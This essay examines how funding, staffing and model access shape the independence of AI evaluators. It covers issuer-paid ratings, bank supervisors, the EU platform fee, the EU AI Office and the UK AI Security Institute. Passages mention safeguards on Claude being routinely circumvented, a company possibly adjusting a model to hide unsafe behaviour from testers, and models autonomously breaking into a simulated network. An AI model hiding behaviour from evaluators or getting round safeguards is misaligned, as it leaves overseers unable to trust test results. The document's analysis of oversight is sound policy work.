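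The think tank PPI defends having issuers pay for ratings, partly by arguing that ratings still ranked securities correctly in the crisis. Securities with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years, even among mortgage securities. But an agency can rank securities correctly and still rate all of them too highly. An AI evaluator could similarly be right that one model is safer than another while understating the danger of both.

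### An evaluator's incentives in dollars

An example with invented numbers shows how the Gujarat changes might affect an AI evaluator. Suppose the evaluator makes a profit of $200,000 a year from testing one developer's models and expects to keep the contract for three more years, for a total of $600,000 in future profit. It has just noticed what looks like a serious flaw, and confirming and documenting it would cost $80,000 in staff time.

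The developer drops its evaluator 60% of the time after a bad report and 10% of the time after a clean one. Reporting the flaw therefore raises the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, at an expected cost of $300,000. Including staff time, reporting the flaw costs the evaluator $380,000. If the evaluator leaves the flaw out, it has a 5% chance of being discovered anyway, which would cost the evaluator $1 million in other business. The expected cost of hiding the flaw is therefore $50,000, which is $330,000 less than the cost of reporting it.

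If a second team re-tests 20% of reports and finds a hidden flaw three-quarters of the time, the chance of exposure rises by 15 percentage points and the expected cost of hiding the flaw rises to $200,000.

| Arrangement | Cost of reporting the flaw | Cost of hiding it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $380,000 | $50,000 | Hiding, by $330,000 |
| Central fund pays, developer chooses | $380,000 | $50,000 | Hiding, by $330,000 |
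| Developer chooses and pays, with re-tests | $380,000 | $200,000 | Hiding, by $180,000 |
| Outside body assigns at a fixed fee, no re-tests | $80,000 | $50,000 | Hiding, by $30,000 |
| Outside body assigns at a fixed fee, with re-tests | $80,000 | $200,000 | Reporting, by $120,000 |

Pooled payment makes no difference here if the developer can still drop the evaluator. Pooling would matter if the developer could also offer extra money for a clean report or bargain the fee down until careful testing lost money, as seems to have happened in Gujarat. Assignment by an outside body makes the largest difference, because the evaluator's next contract no longer depends on pleasing the developer. But assignment alone gives the evaluator no reason to spend $80,000 confirming a flaw that nobody else may ever find, so re-tests are needed to provide one. Without assignment, re-tests would have to cover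 more than 44% of reports to work.

A bonus for accuracy would add little in this example. If the evaluator lost a $40,000 bonus whenever the second team exposed a hidden flaw, hiding a flaw would cost it only another $6,000 on average. Bonuses matter more when exposure has few other consequences. That may be why the bonus in Gujarat, where the experiment set no penalty for inaccurate auditors in its first year, seemed to have an effect.

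The example assumes that the evaluator cares only about money, but many evaluators would report the flaw even if they lost money by doing so. The incentives could still affect them, because an evaluator that would never hide a confirmed flaw might decide not to spend $80,000 investigating an odd result.

### Assigning evaluators when there are few of them

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, which all took the same kinds of measurements. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on testing frontier AI for safety at specialised charities and government-backed institutes. Many of these organisations also specialise. If only two can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, choosing between them at random leaves a developer with little uncertainty about which one it will get.

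Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer matters more than making that choice at random. An outside administrator could choose evaluators by expertise and use a lottery only when several were equally suitable. Kalkar and colleagues' proposed common fund for AI would have such an administrator. Developers or the government might put pressure on the administrator, so it should publish its reasons for each choice.

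Assignments might also need to last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest this for complicated audits in which the auditor first has to learn the client's books. An AI evaluator likewise has to learn a developer's systems. A fixed term of two or three years would avoid repeating that work every year, provided the developer could not end the term early or decide whether to renew it.

Because there are so few developers, an evaluator could also become too dependent on each one's fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other fields treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator that worked equally for six developers and nobody else would get about 17% of its fees from each. Pooled payment would help, because an evaluator that lost one assignment could get others from the same fund.

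Evaluators could also be more careful if there were only a few well-known ones, since each would have a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that in American financial markets, even very concentrated industries have produced unreliable reports when nobody supervised them.

### Access to the model

A factory in Gujarat that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them. An AI developer that volunteers for evaluation could more easily refuse an evaluator it had not chosen. Random assignment therefore needs either a legal duty to accept the evaluator or a strong commercial reason, such as an insurer or large customer that insists on it.

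Developers have a legitimate concern about letting outsiders examine unreleased models and trade secrets. The administrator could address most of it by vetting a pool of evaluators for security in advance. Developers could object to a member of the pool only before evaluators were assigned to models. They would have to give a reason, and someone other than the developer would have to judge it.

The research on bond ratings also suggests a risk that developers may tell an assigned evaluator less than they would tell one they hired. The evaluator might then be more independent but know less about the model. To prevent this, the terms of access would have to specify what the developer must provide, including technical documents and staff who can answer questions.

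Many evaluators also want access for their own research. Suppose that in the earlier example this access is worth $240,000 to the evaluator, and that a bad report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. An honest bad report then costs the evaluator an extra $120,000 on average, which cancels the advantage of assignment and re-tests. If an administrator controlled only the audit contracts, the developer could still use research access to pressure the evaluator.

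### Testing the same model twice

The engineers in Gujarat used the same methods as the auditors and sampled from the same places. AI evaluators would find it harder to repeat a test this closely, because developers often change a model or the software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* says a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. If a second team tests a newer version and gets a different answer, nobody can tell whether the first team was careless or the developer has since fixed the problem.

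The developer would therefore have to keep a copy of the exact version that the first team tested, with the same settings and safeguards, and give the second team as much time and computing power as the first had. The second team should also run each test many times, since a model's answers to the same question can vary. Neither team should let the developer keep the test questions.

Even with identical access, a difference between the teams' results would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, because finding a way past a model's safeguards takes ingenuity and the second team might just have had a better idea. One missed flaw is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. A pattern of missed flaws would be stronger evidence, especially if the evaluator missed more of them in models from developers that could give it work.

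Paying for agreement with the second team, as Gujarat did, could backfire for the same reason. An evaluator who found an obscure flaw might lose money because the second team missed it, which would encourage evaluators to stick to standard tests that anyone can repeat. It would be safer to give the second team the first team's notes and pay a bonus for each serious flaw the second team could reproduce. People who had not seen the notes could search separately for flaws the first team had missed or left out.

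## Levies set by law: bank supervisors, audit inspectors and the EU's platform fee

A levy, unlike the FDA's user fees, applies by law to every firm in a class, whether or not the firm wants anything from the agency. It extends to a whole industry the approach now used in Gujarat, where factories pay a fixed price to auditors they cannot choose. In principle, a firm can't get softer treatment by threatening to withhold its money. American banks could get around this by choosing which class they belonged to.

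### Banks that picked their supervisor

An American bank needs a charter, or licence to operate, and the type of charter determines who supervises it. In the 2000s the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised national banks, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings institutions known as thrifts. State agencies supervised state-chartered banks alongside a federal supervisor. The two federal offices and most state agencies got their money from compulsory charges that rose with a bank's size. But a bank could apply for a different charter, and if it got one, its payments would go to another agency.

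Washington Mutual, the largest thrift under the OTS, paid the agency at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by Senate investigators. The OTS oversaw about 765 institutions in 2009, so Washington Mutual had been paying roughly a hundred times as much as the average thrift. John Reich, the head of the OTS, called Washington Mutual his "biggest constituent", InvestmentNews reported in *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* (2010).

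The bank's failure in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. The Senate investigators counted more than 500 serious deficiencies that OTS examiners had identified there between 2004 and 2008, but the agency did not force the bank to fix its lending. The OTS also resisted attempts by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to step in. The leniency therefore came mostly after the inspection, when senior officials decided what to do about the findings.

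In March 2007 Countrywide Financial, one of the biggest US mortgage lenders, exchanged its national bank charter for a thrift charter. Its supervisor changed from the Comptroller's office, which lost a large payer, to the OTS. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* names Countrywide among the firms whose interests the Senate investigators thought the OTS had promoted. A thrift charter had other attractions for a mortgage lender, so the move doesn't prove that Countrywide wanted a softer supervisor. But every large bank's supervisor could see that it might lose income in the same way, even if the bank never mentioned leaving.

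The fees were probably not the only reason the OTS was weak. The Senate subcommittee also blamed weak regulatory standards and infighting between agencies (*Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*). Congress abolished the OTS in 2010, though banks can still move between state and national charters.

### Did the fees make supervisors lenient?

Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, found that American banks that paid higher fees faced more lenient regulation, which their model predicts when the regulator's budget is tight. In any such study, the effect of fees is hard to separate from the effect of size, because banks that pay high fees are also big, and big banks have more lobbyists and more allies in Congress.

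Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare how the two supervisors applied the same rules to the same bank. An earlier version of the paper reports that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital, when the federal supervisor was in charge. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures.

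State supervisors objected to this. In American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, one critic said the research was biased because two of its four economists worked in the Federal Reserve system, whose examiners did well in the comparison. Amit Seru, one of the other two, replied that he could not have done the work without colleagues who had access to the confidential ratings. The fixed schedule is a good defence against the charge of bias, since nobody could choose which banks each side examined.

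Fees may not explain why state supervisors were more lenient than the federal examiners who alternated with them. State agencies charged these banks for supervision and the federal examiners generally did not, but the two also differed in other ways. The January 2012 version of the study attributed part of the gap to industry capture. In the later version, summarised in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, the economists attributed it to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and their smaller resources. They found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient in the hope of industry jobs. An underfunded supervisor worried about local employment could be just as lenient if taxpayers, rather than banks, paid for the supervision.

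### Charging the audit firms' clients

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gets most of its money from listed companies, not from the audit firms it inspects. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, each company pays a share of the board's budget in proportion to its stock-market value. Brokers and dealers also contribute, and the audit firms pay comparatively small registration fees.

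Unlike a bank, an audit firm can't switch to another inspector, because every firm that audits a listed company has to register with the board. A listed company could avoid the charge by leaving the stock market, but thousands of others share the bill, so its departure would barely affect the board's funding.

Audit firms have other ways to influence the board. KPMG got the board's secret inspection lists by hiring its staff, which no funding rule would have prevented. Politicians have influence too. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget every year, and in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, though the provision was removed in the Senate.

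An AI version of this arrangement would charge the large companies that buy frontier AI instead of the developers. Buyers have their own reasons to want new models quickly, much as investors sometimes want generous credit ratings. But if 5,000 companies shared a $100 million bill, they would pay an average of $20,000 each, and the evaluator would not depend on any single buyer. Collecting the money would take more work than billing a handful of developers.

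### The EU's fee on very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act covers illegal and harmful content online. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and since 2023 their owners have paid the European Commission a yearly fee for supervising them.

The Commission sets the platform fee each year by estimating what supervision will cost in the following year and dividing that sum by the number of services. It then adjusts each service's share according to how many people in the EU use it. A company's total fee can't exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year, a ceiling that press reports often mistake for the rate.

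Because of the ceiling, a company that made no profit owes nothing, however many users it has and however much work it causes. The Commission charged a total of €58.2 million in 2024 (Euronews, 2025), which almost exactly matches its cost forecast, so profitable companies must have covered what the unprofitable ones did not pay.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that supervision in 2025 used €42.6 million of that money, leaving a surplus of €15.7 million that the Commission will take into account when it calculates costs for 2027. About half of the surplus arose because the Commission hired people later than planned. The fee paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time posts: 92 filled by contract agents (who have temporary contracts), 34 by permanent officials and temporary agents, and 12 by experts on loan from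 national governments. In 2025 the Commission charged another €54.8 million for 2026, and every company paid on time.

The OTS earned more when it supervised more or larger thrifts, so losing Washington Mutual would have left its budget short. The Commission instead works out its costs and then divides them among the platforms. If a platform closes or drops below 45 million users, the others pay more and the Commission still gets its money, as long as those platforms have not reached the ceiling on their fees.

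The fee has not obviously made the Commission timid. In 2025 it opened four formal proceedings, sent seven sets of preliminary findings and fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows what the Commission would have done with tax money alone, but it does show that the Commission sometimes acts against the companies that pay it.

The better-documented pressure came from abroad. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, write that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats. Those cases fell under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which has no supervisory fee. PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee* reported in July 2025 that the Commission did not intend to propose one. Tax funding did not protect the Commission, and a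 levy would not have either, because Washington was threatening European exports, not the supervisor's budget. A levy might have paid for more staff, though. Zenner and Koomen put the staff shortage for supervision under the Act at 76%.

### Meta and TikTok challenge their bills

Meta and TikTok went to court over their first fee bills, from November 2023. The Commission had relied on two outside data firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, to count users, according to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). Meta and TikTok said the method was flawed and produced disproportionate fees.

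On 10 September 2025 the court annulled both decisions on procedural grounds. It held that the method for counting users was so essential to the fee that the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a more formal type of EU rule, rather than attaching it to individual bills. The court found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025), the bills stay in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final so that the Commission can redo them.

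The rulings did not decide whether outside estimates are a fair way to count users, as Tar and Newman (2025) noted in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*. The Commission appealed the Meta ruling on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, and has also appealed the TikTok ruling. The 12 months can't begin until those appeals end.

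Other companies have since challenged the fee, and by March 2026 there were eleven cases, including ones from Google, Amazon and Zalando. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the companies also object to the Commission's use of the whole group's profits. The amounts are small for businesses of this size. Meta put its fee for 2024 at €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). The companies may care more about the precedent, since other laws could include a similar fee.

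The companies that sued over the EU's platform fee all paid it while their cases were under way. The cases have taken up lawyers' time, but the Commission has not yet lost any income for supervision.

### How the EU pays for its AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the Commission and runs on the EU's general budget. Unlike the Commission's platform supervisors, it does not charge the companies it oversees. While setting up the office, the Commission told member states that it expected no extra money in the EU's budget plan for 2021 to 2027, according to Euronews (2024). It planned to move 20 staff from within the Commission and recruit 80 from elsewhere, for a total of about 100. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of what the British institute started with.

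The EU AI Office's duties have grown faster than its staff. The AI Act makes the office solely responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, order evaluations and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. By mid-2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

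More money might not fill those posts quickly. Transformer found 2025 job advertisements offering $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, and the pay scales leave managers little room to match outside offers. Staff must be EU citizens, and hiring takes months, so some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. The office has recruited from Google and the British institute, but at least two of its staff left for the British institute in 2025. Hiring funded by the platform fee also ran late that year, even though the money arrived on time.

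Many of the office's technology specialists are contract agents, whose contracts in the Commission's departments can last no more than six years in total. They know from the start that they will need another employer, and an AI lab is an obvious one. National experts on loan have a job to return to, but a government that hosts a large AI company still pays them.

The AI Office can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, including members of its scientific panel, which advises it and can alert it to serious risks. The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone when doing panel work, and the office must publish their declarations of interests. These rules are clear about someone who currently works for a developer, but less clear about an academic whose research grant from a lab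 has just ended or who hopes for a job there next year.

Experts' independence matters more when they get deep access to a developer's models. Under draft rules described by the law firm CMS, the Commission could require a developer to open its source code and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An expert who had seen them could be valuable to a competitor. Zenner and Koomen propose tighter rules for a new EU enforcement agency. Outside advisers would list past as well as present commercial ties on a standing register, and would have to wait before advising on matters affecting a former client. A substantiated complaint from anyone would lead to a hearing before an independent board.

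### Fees that AI developers already pay, and some proposals

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026). *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had 159 million users in the EU. The designation makes its owner, OpenAI, subject to the EU's platform fee, although OpenAI would owe nothing after a year without profit. Google and Meta were already paying the fee for their search and social media services.

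The EU's platform fee pays for supervising designated services on issues such as illegal content and risks to children. It does not fund model testing under the AI Act. A developer that sells only to businesses and has no mass-market product in the EU would not pay it.

Zenner and Koomen propose an agency that would take over enforcement against platforms and an estimated 10 to 14 developers of general-purpose AI models. It would receive the existing platform fee, and the EU would add similar fees to laws that lack one. They argue that companies and governments would find it harder to deprive such an agency of money than one that depends on yearly appropriations. This seems right if the law fixes the fee for a long period. But the fee would do little for independence if the agency remained part of the Commission, so they also want a separate board to make the final decisions.

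The head of Mistral, a French AI developer, has proposed a levy of 1% to 1.5% of revenue from AI models sold in Europe. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*, the proceeds would go to cultural industries. None of the money would fund testing, but a levy to fund an AI institute would need a far lower rate.

### Raising $100 million from frontier developers

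Suppose a government wants to raise $100 million a year for testing, somewhat less than the £100 million ($135 million) the British institute started with, by charging five frontier developers in proportion to their AI revenue. If those revenues total $120 billion, as in the invented figures below, the rate is 0.083%, or 83 cents per $1,000 of sales.

| Developer | Yearly AI revenue | Bill | Bill if A leaves and the total stays at $100 million |
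|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $41.7 million | none |
| B | $40 billion | $33.3 million | $57.1 million |
| C | $20 billion | $16.7 million | $28.6 million |
| D | $8 billion | $6.7 million | $11.4 million |
| E | $2 billion | $1.7 million | $2.9 million |

The bills are tiny compared with the companies' sales, but developer A supplies 42% of the institute's income. That is about three times the share of the OTS's income that came from Washington Mutual.

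If the law fixes the rate at 0.083% and A leaves, the institute's income drops to $58.3 million. Its managers would know this when deciding on a damaging report about A. Under a fixed rate, the institute also receives more money when developers sell more, which gives it a small reason not to delay a popular release. If the law fixes the total instead, the other four developers make up the difference and the institute loses no income. Their bills rise by 71%, and B now supplies 57% of the money. They would probably complain to the legislature, which could cut the levy for everyone.

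A would be unlikely to leave the country just to avoid the bill. If the levy applied to every developer selling frontier AI there, A would have to give up all those sales to save $41.7 million. Disputing what counts as AI revenue would be cheaper. If A sold much of its AI as part of office software and persuaded the authorities that only $20 billion of its revenue came from AI, its bill would fall to $22.2 million and everyone else's would rise by a third. The law could reduce such disputes by basing the levy on something easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, though developers would then dispute that measurement.

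Capping each company's share would not help much when so few companies pay. If no developer could supply more than a quarter of the budget, A, B and C would each pay $25 million, and D and E would have to cover the other $25 million. D would pay $20 million on revenue of $8 billion, five times A's rate as a share of revenue.

A could also go to court. The dispute over Meta's and TikTok's 2023 bills has already lasted about three years. If A could withhold payment for that long, and the levy had no way to recover the money elsewhere, the institute would be $125 million short. The law should therefore require companies to pay first and sue afterwards, as the platforms have done in the EU. The institute might still have to refund some of the money. If a court cut A's bill by a quarter, the refund for three years would be about $31 million, nearly a third of a year's budget. The treasury should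 bear that risk, because otherwise the institute could be testing A's models while worrying about how much it might owe the company.

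## The UK AI Security Institute: public money and staff from AI companies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), like the EU AI Office, is funded by taxes, so a developer that dislikes its findings can't cut its income by leaving the country or disputing a bill. Developers can still influence AISI because several of its leaders have worked for them, it needs their permission to test unreleased models, and it is part of a government that wants them to invest in Britain.

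### What taxpayers provide

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a separate legal body. Ministers can therefore change its budget, leaders or remit without a new law.

The AI Security Institute says on its website that it receives £66 million per financial year and has "long-term resourcing commitments", but it doesn't say how long they last. It also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers, so it needs less free computing from technology companies.

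In October 2026 the Chancellor promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over how many years. The money would raise AISI's yearly funding by about 60%, to £106 million, if spread over three years, and would nearly triple it if spent in one. The period matters for independence because an institute that knows its budget for three years can publish an embarrassing report without worrying about next year's money.

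### Leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ

Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor and entrepreneur. Adam Beaumont, who served as interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. By November 2026 AISI had two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

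AISI has more than 100 technical staff, with experience in companies, universities and charities. Some may be biased towards a former employer. Kubic and colleagues found that this kind of bias faded slowly among SEC accountants. If it fades at the same rate at AISI, testers who joined from an AI lab when the institute opened in 2023 should be losing it about now, while recent recruits would still have it.

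A government could afford to narrow the pay gap between a small institute and AI developers. Paying each of 100 technical staff an extra £200,000 a year would cost £20 million, or 30% of AISI's £66 million. The Chancellor's £120 million would cover that for six years. Ministers might struggle to justify such salaries to other civil servants, and some staff would still be drawn to developers by the chance to work on the newest models. But higher pay would make testers less likely to treat AISI as a step towards a better-paid job.

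Two former AISI leaders took other public roles in 2026. Ollie Ilott, an earlier director, was chosen in August to lead a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

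Neither joined a developer, but people who run a government institute may be unusually keen on public service, so the moves of ordinary testers would be more informative. AISI could publish how many of its departing staff join developers each year, and how many of those had recently tested their new employer's models.

### Shares and later jobs

Like all civil servants, AISI's staff must declare outside interests, including shares, that could conflict with their work. They also need permission for some jobs after they leave, and the government can make them wait before starting or forbid them to lobby former colleagues. A ban on lobbying would not stop a former tester from leaking secret tests to a lab, as inspectors leaked inspection plans to KPMG.

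AISI's website describes its leaders' careers but not their financial interests. This matters most for a chair with a background in technology investment, because a chair can influence which risks an institute studies without changing any test results. The website could include a register of each leader's AI holdings, noting any they have sold and any decisions they recuse themselves from. This would let outsiders check for conflicts of interest and would protect leaders who have none from unfounded suspicion.

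### How AISI gets access to models

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to let the British government test their models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The agreed wording, "early or priority access", left most of the details open. Officials then asked for the models' weights, which would have let them examine the models more deeply than they could by chatting with them. The labs ruled this out because they worried that other governments would want the same and that hostile groups might steal the weights.

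The government dropped its request for model weights once it became clear that its planned tests would work through a chat interface. Officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake, and they thought it better to keep the labs friendly than to risk losing access. The concession was reasonable if officials were right about what the tests needed, though it can look like the institute was giving in to the companies it tests. It also limited what AISI could test. Irving told TIME that ruling out dangerous behaviour with more confidence would take further experiments, some of which only the labs could run, given the access AISI then had. He added that AISI would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

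AISI got more of what it wanted on keeping its tests secret. Its researchers worried that a company watching the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The labs agreed not to log AISI's tests on their servers or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, AISI's testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models. They ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that can plan advanced experiments on one can do so on the other. The arrangement protects AISI's choice of tests as long as the labs keep their promise, which would be hard to verify from outside.

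"We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid under a voluntary system. Before the 2024 election, Labour had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. But when an MP asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for AISI, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Another minister gave much the same answer that October to a question about binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records both answers.

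The government was still relying on persuasion on 30 November 2026, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for international limits on AI. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but they could decline it.

### A government that wants AI investment

British ministers also have economic reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. Britain's AI industry was worth £5.8 billion in 2023, and TIME pointed out that the heads of the leading companies could help it grow or take business elsewhere. The government's February 2025 press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced both AISI's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy.

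Leung's work also combined the two aims. Until September 2026 she was both AISI's technology chief and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a role that covered economic growth as well as national security. When she stepped down, the AI minister thanked her for building up AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. Combining the jobs meant that a serious test result could reach the Prime Minister quickly, but it also gave someone with influence over AISI's technical work a reason to care how its reports would affect investment. The government plans to appoint a new adviser, and could avoid this conflict by choosing somebody with no management role at AISI.

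The October 2026 package that gave AISI its extra £120 million also included a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The government is contributing £100 million to the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from AISI, and the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. But the project could suffer if the government's relations with either company deteriorated, which might make ministers less willing to support AISI in a dispute.

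The government has also become an investor in AI. In April 2026 it set up a £500 million unit to back British AI firms, according to SecurityBrief UK's *UK government launches GBP £500m Sovereign AI Unit* (2026), and the Chancellor later added £60 million to the unit's fund. The unit focuses on start-ups and growing firms, so a conflict with AISI's testing of the largest developers is unlikely for now. If a firm the unit had invested in began building frontier models, AISI would be testing a company in which the government had a stake.

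AISI tests companies' models and also helps make them safer, and it has expanded a research partnership with Google DeepMind. This can benefit the public, because finding a weakness is of little use if nobody fixes it. But testers who helped design a safeguard may be reluctant to report that it doesn't work. AISI could have people who had no part in the design do the later testing.

Governments can have close contact with developers without going easy on them. Burnham told MPs that his proposals drew partly on recent conversations with people at the labs, some of whom thought that governments needed to intervene. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that the proposals included independent checks by experts who might work inside the companies. Still, developers who help shape the rules can steer governments towards the ones they would find easiest to follow. AISI should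 be especially careful about this because Burnham has asked it to publish details of new international standards and asked companies to work with it on them.

### Company money for the Alignment Project

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund to which AI developers contribute. It supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund began with £15 million, and its partners included Anthropic, Amazon and Canada's AI safety institute (Greenberg, *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*). OpenAI later pledged £5.6 million, which, with support from Microsoft and others, brought the total to more than £27 million (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

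OpenAI's pledge is about a fifth of the fund but does not pay for AISI's tests. If OpenAI withdrew after a damaging report, AISI could continue testing, though it would have less money to give outside researchers. OpenAI therefore has much less leverage over AISI than Washington Mutual had over its supervisor.

The larger risk is that company money affects which questions researchers study. The project offers grants of up to £1 million, enough to support a small research group for several years. Developers would probably welcome grants for techniques they could use in their products, but they might be less keen on research into whether those techniques fail in ways that should delay a release. Applicants could guess this and avoid studying such failures without any donor intervening.

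An expert board guides the project, and its members include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser, Andrea Lincoln and Zico Kolter. Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, so OpenAI has had a link to the fund's advisers as well as its finances. Guiding a fund is different from choosing each grant, and Kolter is a well-qualified researcher. The simplest safeguard would be for advisers with a role at a donor company to stay out of decisions that affect that company. AISI could also publish who scored the applications and whether donors had any say, and require donors to commit their money before they know who will receive it.

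### The change of name

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The institute also got a new team to study criminal misuse of AI jointly with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

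Critics saw a move towards the military. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to AISI's partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory at a time when large AI companies were bringing their models into national security work. It argued that such models have security weaknesses. If the government comes to rely on a developer's model for defence, it will be a customer as well as a tester, and could find a damaging report about that model inconvenient.

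The case for the change is that governments need to understand threats to the public before they can respond, and that a security institute can work closely with intelligence agencies. DSIT argued in its statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, that only countries with a deep knowledge of AI could build the capacity their citizens need. AISI's cyber tests support the case for the change, since it designed the later ones with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's network defence specialists.

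AISI's research since then has been broader than its name suggests. It still studies whether people can keep control of AI systems, how AI might manipulate people, and how society can adapt, and it published a large study in *Science* on how AI models persuade people. The clearest loss is research on bias, such as a model treating job applicants unfairly, which the government explicitly ruled out as a focus. That helped developers in one respect, by giving them one less kind of test to worry about. But there is no good evidence that they asked for the change, and ministers had their own reasons to talk about security, so it would be hard to call it regulatory capture.

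### What AISI publishes

AISI has published some findings that developers would probably prefer to keep private. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude and found that people could "routinely" get around its safeguards. They also found that the model did better than any other they had tested on software tasks that might speed up AI research.

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls, in every completed run and without human help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest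 cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences.

AISI was open about the test's limits. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. Reporting the setup error is a good sign, because it made AISI's own work look less careful.

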